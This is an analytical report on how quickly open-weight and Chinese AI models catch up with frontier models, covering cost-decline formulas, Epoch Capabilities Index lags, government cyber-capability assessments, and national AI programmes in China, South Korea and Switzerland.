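The cost of training an image recognition model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power AI chips gave per dollar doubled every two years and that better algorithms halved the operations needed every nine months. Together, these improvements would cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year, close to the actual fall.

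In Pilz and colleagues' model, falling costs have two effects. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and every developer can get better performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest investors still reach new capabilities first because they start with the most money.

Suppose a leader with a budget of $100 million has just reached a new capability, and the cost of reaching it then falls sixfold each year. A company has $10 million to spend and a university has $500,000.

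| Years later | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | What the leader's $100 million buys, compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | The leader | 1 |
| 1 | $16.7 million | The leader | 6 times as much |
| 2 | $2.8 million | The leader and the company | 36 times as much |
| 3 | $0.46 million | All three | 216 times as much |

By the third year even the university can train such a model, but the leader can train a far better one. Leaders may pull further ahead if they also raise their spending, as they have in practice. They may lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment has made little difference. A leader may still keep its customers, because they are used to its products.

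The assumption that all developers share the same improvements was already doubtful when Pilz and colleagues wrote. An advance that a company keeps to itself lowers only that company's costs. OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019, but it revealed almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

### How long a follower takes

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for the lag. Let C be the amount a leader spends to reach a capability, and let the cost of that capability fall by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C / g<sup>t</sup>. A follower with a budget of C / R can afford it when the two amounts are equal:

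C / g<sup>t</sup> = C / R

g<sup>t</sup> = R

t = ln R / ln g

With R = 11 and g = 6, the lag is 2.40 / 1.79 = 1.34 years, or about 16 months. Other values give these lags in months:

| Follower's budget | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| An eleventh | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| A hundredth | 50 | 31 | 24 |

Outspending rivals is a rather weak defence, because a leader's head start grows only with the logarithm of its spending advantage. If costs fall sixfold a year, doubling that advantage adds less than five months to the head start.

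A follower's compute budget usually grows too. If it grows by a factor of h each year, the lag shortens to ln R / (ln g + ln h). The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. A follower that started with an eleventh of the leader's compute and expanded at that rate would need only nine months. This adjustment is unnecessary when R compares the leader's training run with the run the follower eventually carried out, because that run already reflects the follower's growth.

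### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI publishes estimates that make it possible to try the formula on real models.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Moonshot AI |
| Release | 7 August 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (speculative) | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (likely) |
| ECI score, with range | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |

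Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, so at g = 6 it should have needed 16 months to catch up. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower, a difference that is small compared with the uncertainty in either score. Moonshot's next version, K2.6, passed GPT-5's score in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. If falling compute requirements alone explained how soon K2.5 followed GPT-5, they would have to fall about 170-fold a year, which is far above any serious estimate.

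Part of the explanation may be that GPT-5 used less compute than Epoch AI estimates. OpenAI has not published the figure. If GPT-5 used half the estimated amount, the predicted lag would fall to just under 12 months, still twice the actual lag.

The formula also assumes that the leader uses no more compute than the capability requires, but a leader in a hurry may use more. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is about 86 times as much as K2.5 used, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. The formula predicts that Moonshot would need two and a half years to match Grok 4, but Moonshot did so in under seven months. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

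Release dates understate the lag, since OpenAI had GPT-5 before the public did. Moonshot may have saved compute by training on American models' answers, as Anthropic alleges. K2.5's total does not include the compute used to train those models. Some of the catching up may also be limited to benchmarks.

The public evidence does not show how much each of these contributed. Adding the full effect of diffusion to g would also count part of that effect twice. Researchers estimate g by comparing models from many developers and measuring how much the compute needed for a given score has fallen. Those developers read one another's papers, shared software and sometimes trained on one another's models. If imitation makes a follower's model more efficient, that model raises the estimate of g.

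A follower cut off from everyone else's work would have to rely on its own progress. If it could reduce costs only threefold a year, it would need 26 months to overcome an elevenfold disadvantage. By this estimate, access to other developers' advances would save it ten months.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Estimates of g vary. In December 2025, Epoch AI wrote that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. The same month, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Using the second estimate instead of the first shortens the lag in the earlier example from 26 months to 16.

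Progress may have sped up since then. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) records how well OpenAI's pretrained models predict text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research may have taken effect at once. If so, the pace should slow again.

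The prediction error cannot be converted directly into g, because it measures only pretraining and many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI (137 against 149), according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities. An outside estimate, in *My picture of the present in AI*, similarly attributes perhaps 60–80% of overall progress to algorithms.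 For comparison, the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, but the database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest.

Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the gap in training compute between Anthropic and its followers is smaller than outsiders had assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) took it as bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters may be enough. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that an earlier series of Claude models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and cut that estimate to around a quarter of that figure. But Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because Kaplan only said "most".

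A smaller training run does not necessarily make Anthropic easier to catch. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the total compute for training a finished model leaves out the experiments that made it efficient. If Anthropic's advantage lies mainly in unpublished methods, a follower would have to discover those methods itself, copy them, or use more training compute than Anthropic did to match its model.

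## How far behind the followers are

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To measure its lag, find the date on which a leader first reached that score and count the days between the two releases. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 fall just short, at 150.0 and 149.7. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. K2.6 was therefore at least this far behind:

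18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or about five months

The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. By 28 May, K2.6 would have been 191 days behind.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead of K2.6 on the day K2.6 came out. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, C, and on two properties of the benchmark, its difficulty, D, and its slope, s:

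expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, and nobody has to decide how much each benchmark should count.

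On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50% and a model at 158 should score 83%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120, the same two models would score 99.8% and almost 100%. Easy tests therefore make followers look level with leaders even when they are well behind.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting GPT-5 at 150, but other models' scores can change as new results arrive. Moonshot's original Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the May 2026 table. Its gap with GPT-5 shrank from 15 points to 9, although neither model had changed.

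### Looking back and looking ahead

A backward lag like K2.6's measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Predicting how long a new capability will stay exclusive requires the forward-looking gap, which is the time until a follower reaches today's frontier. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. If a follower is 8 points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year, the backward lag is 8/14 of a year, or about 7 months. If the follower gains 10 points a year, it will need 8/10 of a year, or nearly 10 months, to reach the leader's present level.

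*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated in July how far Kimi K3 was behind the American frontier. Its pseudonymous author used early benchmark results to calculate an ECI score of 155.5, which put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The analyst also estimated when Moonshot, K3's developer, would match Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model launched on 7 April, whose score scaling01 estimated at 161. If Moonshot kept improving at its usual rate, it would reach that score around 23 December, eight and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch. At the slower rate of Chinese models as a group, it would take 11 months from that launch.

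Mythos Preview had no effect on K3's backward lag, because K3's score was not close to Mythos Preview's. A leader can make a large advance without changing the backward lag. The forward gap reflects the advance, but it is a forecast that depends on the trend the forecaster chooses.

### Results for general ability

Because the lag changes every day, Epoch AI prefers averages. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months, or 8 points (90% interval: 7–11).

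The four-month figure rests on a lenient test of whether followers have caught up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as caught up if it scores higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

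Converting points to months suggests a similar figure. According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months. People usually want to know how long ago a closed model first did as well, and for early 2026 six or seven months is probably a better answer than four.

The choice of starting date can matter as much as the rule. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scored slightly below OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, seven and a half months earlier, but had announced it and published test results in December 2024. Depending on the rule and the date, the open-weight lag in late 2025 was between three months and about a year.

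Later measurements use other scales. In September 2026, Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete half the time. It put the open-weight lag at about 4.4 months. The task length closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long:

2<sup>4.4 / 5.5</sup> = 1.74

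The newest figures are from 3 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Measured to 23 October, when the model became available through the API, it was 52 days. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. By Raschka's figures, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, so Moonshot cut the lag by a month without pretraining a new model.

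### One model, several lags

Kimi K3 shows how much the answer depends on the index. The table counts every lag from the model's launch on 16 July 2026.

| Scale | K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.8 months |
| ECI, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, compared using long-run trends | 6.1 months |

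scaling01 argues that the Intelligence Index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it, and K3 is good at both. The ECI estimate included FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

K3 looked even stronger on the benchmarks Moonshot chose, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Most of the 35 tested agents or vision, and none covered hacking, biology or very long documents.

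Even in everyday work, the gap varies by task. Mozilla reported that K3 led a ranking of models for writing website code, based on blind votes by developers. In expert-graded office work, K3 trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. On Epoch AI's test of understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

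### Hacking ability

Governments test hacking ability closely because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

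The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

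Long attacks may be harder for followers because one failed step can stop further progress. But AISI considers its results on long attacks weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

The American government's counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older, but its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Epoch AI compared groups of models and found the reverse, a longer lag in hacking than overall. In October it put the open-weight lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight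 model. The studies use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match, so they do not show whether followers are especially slow in hacking.

UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released its weights. The main test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The Decoder gives the exact scores.

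| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

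The institutes did not convert these scores into months, and a large difference in scores can build up quickly. On the same benchmark, CAISI had measured 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks before K3, and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI describes the advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April as among the largest it has seen in hacking, and warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. The joint test was also small, and the testers switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure their full capabilities, which ordinary customers don't get.

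Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so a poor result on a hacking test may be weak evidence of what the company can build.

### Training for the test

Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Its lag estimates rely on public results, so they may be too low.

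CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this explanation. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, competition mathematics (public) | 95.5% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
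| GPQA Diamond, science questions (public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, hacking (public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation, because GLM-5.2 was also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. The first two benchmarks are so easy for current models that they leave almost no room for a gap. To separate the effects of practice and difficulty, testers would need public and private benchmarks that are equally hard.

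Testing conditions can also understate followers' capabilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not try to maximise their performance. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### Models the leaders have not released

These lags all count from the day the leader released its model, although the leader had the capability earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, according to scaling01. The general public had to wait for Fable 5, which came out on 9 June and has about the same ECI score.

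This greatly changes the estimated lag of Amazon's Ergo. On Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released its weights on 1 December, because it matched Fable 5. If Anthropic already had that level of ability on 24 February, Ergo was 280 days behind.

A fair comparison would also use an earlier date for the follower, because Amazon had Ergo before the public did. Cloutier and colleagues considered whether longer safety testing by OpenAI and Anthropic makes followers look quicker than they are, but pointed out that the delay before release is not new. Even if Mythos finished training in mid-February, Anthropic released Fable 114 days later, a shorter wait than GPT-4's 218 days. So although the delay makes the lag look too short, it does not explain why the lag would have shrunk since 2023.

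The calculation leaves out some models. Epoch AI can only score a model that has results on enough public benchmarks, and leading companies sometimes keep their strongest models private. Outsiders cannot correct for this omission without knowing what those models can do.

### Three different gaps

The gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States because most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. News reports often treat the two gaps as the same, but they have different histories. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is more than double the three-month average for open-weight models over a similar period. Part of the difference comes from Meta, whose Llama models were among the best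 open-weight models in 2023 and 2024 and so reduced the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one.

By late 2026, the United States had the best closed models, but its best open-weight model was about three months behind China's. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for China's K3.1 Pro and 177 days for the American model Ergo.

Some closed models also trail the frontier. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an API, scored 149.1 on the ECI, 2.5 points below the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released about three weeks later. Meta's Muse Spark, which was closed when it launched in April 2026, scored 155.1, just below the 155.3 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about two months earlier.

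The lead over the nearest closed rival is much shorter. Gemini 3 Pro held the top ECI score for 23 days before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it by 0.3 points. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.3 and 155.9. Two weeks later, Google passed both. These differences are well within the uncertainty of the scores, so the three companies were effectively level. Mythos Preview may have been further ahead when it appeared in April, but GPT-5.5 Pro followed 16 days later with 159.4, within scaling01's estimated range of 158 to 166 for Mythos Preview.

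A company that delays a release risks losing its lead within weeks to a rival with a closed model, while an open-weight model of the same ability is usually months away.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

The studies' methods differ so much that comparing one study's result with another's is a poor way to judge the trend. Comparing earlier and later results from the same method is safer.

| Method | Earlier | Later |
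|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average lag on the ECI | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, hacking tests | 6–10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (models from April to June 2026) |
| Raschka, lag when the weights came out | 71 days (Llama 3.1, July 2024), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3, July 2026), 64 days (K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
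| Cloutier and colleagues, time to match the first model of an era | 8.5 months (o1) | 4.8 months (Claude Opus 4.5) |

Epoch AI's figure rose by a month, but applying the stricter rule changes its estimate by two months. Raschka's figures go up and down, and the lag for Llama 3.1 in 2024 was almost as short as for K3.1 Pro. AISI found a clear reduction, though the finding is based on a few models and one kind of ability.

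Cloutier and colleagues claim that catching up takes half as long in each new era, but they base this on only three eras. They also measure the time needed to match the first model of each era, not the distance to the current leader. When Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had just released Opus 4.7, which was 4.6 ECI points ahead of K2.6. The leaders also release new models more often. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third.

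There is better evidence that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. Mozilla observed that it "resets every release cycle", and the second half of 2026 followed this pattern. After K3 narrowed the gap in July, Chinese companies released no flagship model for about three months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes growing doubts at the time about whether Chinese models could keep up. Then K3.1 Pro arrived, and Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the open-weight gap on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3.

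By 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That overstates how much the gap widened, since K3.1 Pro's own score had fallen from 55 to 46 or 47, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. But the lag on the Progress Index also grew, from 64 days to 93.

The results for general ability since 2024 are consistent with a lag that varies between about two and seven months, with no clear long-term trend. Forecasts differ more than measurements do. Mozilla found that the task length open-weight models could manage was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027,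 but never on the ECI.

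## How governments obtain frontier capabilities

Governments rarely train frontier models themselves. Many rely on domestic companies, which may have learned much from foreign rivals. A government can also download an open-weight model and adapt it for its agencies, or pay for a national model built with published methods. China relies mainly on its companies, although its armed forces also experiment with open-weight models. South Korea and Switzerland have funded national models.

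### China's policy on open models

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), published a plan called "AI+" to spread AI through the economy by 2035. Its targets include more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The cabinet also called for a thriving open-source ecosystem and encouraged universities to give students course credit for open-source work and recognise such work by staff. It promised more public funding and called AI an international public good that China should help developing countries use.

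Alibaba and DeepSeek had been publishing weights for commercial reasons since 2023, so this plan supported an existing practice rather than starting it. China's leaders had also backed open-source software in general since at least the 2021 five-year plan.

In January 2026 eight agencies applied the plan to factories in the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) from MIIT, the industry ministry. By 2027 the agencies want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models and China to have a world-leading open-source ecosystem. They encouraged local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models, and pointed to a national AI investment fund as a source of money. In July *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), from Shanghai's economic commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会), offered up to 20 million yuan (just under $3 million)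 for work on industrial models and related technologies.

Open models fit this policy well because a manufacturer can train one on its own production data without sending the data to a supplier. It can then distil the model into one small enough to run on the factory floor. The agencies advised companies to train, fine-tune and distil models in the cloud and to run lightweight ones close to the machines, where responses must be fast. A steelworks could have a large model label thousands of photographs of defects, train a small model on the labelled photographs and install it on the production line.

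Official support for distillation is not evidence that Beijing wanted companies to copy American models, because the teacher model could be Qwen or DeepSeek as easily as Claude. The phrase "secondary innovation" in the same guidelines is not very strong evidence either. The passage is about improving industrial models after trying them out and does not mention foreign ones, although the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explain the phrase as a euphemism for acquiring foreign technology by buying, copying or stealing it.

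The evidence for the Chinese state's role is much better for some claims than for others.

| Claim about the Chinese government | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It promotes open-source AI | Published plans of the State Council and eight agencies |
| It helps pay for industrial AI | Vouchers, a national fund and Shanghai's support scheme |
| It encourages distillation | Official guidelines for manufacturers, which name no teacher |
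| It knew that companies were distilling American models on a large scale | An allegation by American security agencies, which called it probable |
| It told companies to distil American models | None in the official documents that Reuters reviewed |

Chinese regulators knew of the American complaints by July 2026 at the latest. At meetings in Chengdu that month, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reported. In April, the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, had noted that Chinese leaders were pressing companies to use domestic chips but were not yet putting similar pressure on their training methods. Both accounts are consistent with the government tolerating the practice, but neither shows that the government directs it.

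Beijing's support for open release may also have limits. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and cooperation, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Also in July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3 a few weeks later, and those of K3.1 Pro in November.

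### Military and security uses of open weights

Armed forces have practical reasons to prefer models with open weights. They can run such a model on computers with no internet connection, train it on secret material and keep using it even if the developer objects.

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, which Reuters reported in November 2024. Six Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, fine-tuned a version of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. In their paper, published that June, they reported that it beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this or say whether ChatBIT was in service. Gudibande and colleagues had already shown in 2023 how misleading such comparisons can be for small fine-tuned models.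 ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that military researchers could get and adapt American weights, but poor evidence that they gained a frontier capability.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the project unauthorised, but it had no way to disable the model. A few days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Scale AI, one of the contractors, soon introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 adapted for planning operations and analysing adversaries.

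A year later Chinese military researchers had strong domestic models to choose from. In October 2025 Reuters reported on its review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, which found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based planning system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours.

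These records show what the military wanted to buy and what researchers said they had built, but not how well the systems work or how many are in use. Demand is likely to grow because China's five-year plan for 2026–30 prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes.

Other governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers for defence against hackers. South Korea sped up work on its own cybersecurity model because it feared losing access to foreign ones, as Park (2026) reported in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*.

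### South Korea and the meaning of "from scratch"

South Korea launched its national model programme in June 2025 as a competition. According to Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the government selected five teams, planned to eliminate some at each stage, and asked for a model that performs at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones. The programme costs about 530 billion won ($395 million), according to 윤 (2026), *“전 국민 무료” 한국 정부가 내놓는 AI 서비스, 자세히 들여다봤더니*.

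The teams were supposed to build their models from scratch, and at the start of 2026 a dispute broke out over what that meant. Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, accused Upstage, one of the five teams, of deriving its Solar Open model from an open-weight model by the Chinese company Z.ai. Ko had compared some of the weights in the two models and found them more than 95% alike.

The measure was cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers, a and b, it is:

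similarity = Σ a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ a<sub>i</sub>² × √Σ b<sub>i</sub>²)

A value of 1 means that the lists are identical or differ only in scale. The trouble is that Ko had compared normalisation weights, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady size. In many models these weights are all positive and close to one another. Suppose that the numbers in each list average 1 and typically differ from that average by 0.2. Two completely unrelated lists would then have a similarity of about:

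1 / (1 + 0.2²) = 0.96

Subtracting the average from each list first would reduce the expected similarity to zero. Upstage presented its training records at a public session, and Ko apologised for not checking the claim more carefully.

The case against the internet company Naver was stronger. Naver acknowledged that its model's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers the language model can use, came from Alibaba's Qwen. It argued that the core of the model was its own and that using a proven encoder was a sensible engineering choice. In January the science ministry eliminated Naver, ruling that teams could use open-source work but had to train their models' weights from scratch. The ministry also eliminated the game company NC's AI subsidiary because of its scores, and later admitted the startup Motif Technologies.

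Under this rule a team can copy a published network design but cannot keep the weights of any component. The rule makes sense as a way to have Korean engineers learn to train large models, but less sense as a way to give Korean agencies the best model available. At July 2026 prices, 530 billion won would rent almost 1,200 servers for a year, each able to run Kimi K3.

In August the ministry cut Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Motif objected because its model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores as 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry defended how it weighted the criteria, and the same three teams were still competing in October.

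On that index, none of the three comes near the target of 95% of frontier performance. Upstage, the best of them, scores 79% of what Motif does, and Motif is itself behind the frontier. The ministry uses a different measure, but the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted in August that the programme's evaluation system lagged behind global standards.

The government has since added a second project, due to begin in March 2027, a month after it picks two finalists in the first (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). It plans to invest 3.9 trillion won in 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won in training data, a total of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). Participating companies must match the public money. The aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI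 project next year*). Even if each new chip did the work of ten H100s, the 10,000 chips would provide only about 6% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Bae expects the gap between countries with and without frontier AI to widen, but thinks many industries need cheaper, specialised models, which the first project can supply. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, criticised the government, saying it could have foreseen the problem because American and Chinese AI was already advancing quickly in 2025.

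### Switzerland's fully open model

Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre developed Switzerland's national model, Apertus. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also published the training data and code, which makes Apertus one of the few fully open models. Mozilla cites it as an example of AI that its makers own and could not have rented.

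The developers relied heavily on public work. They started from the standard transformer design, drew much of their text from collections that others had cleaned and published, and adapted open-source training software. They also did their own filtering, removing text from websites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including text collected before the request. About 40% of the training data was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh.

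The larger model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives its training compute as:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

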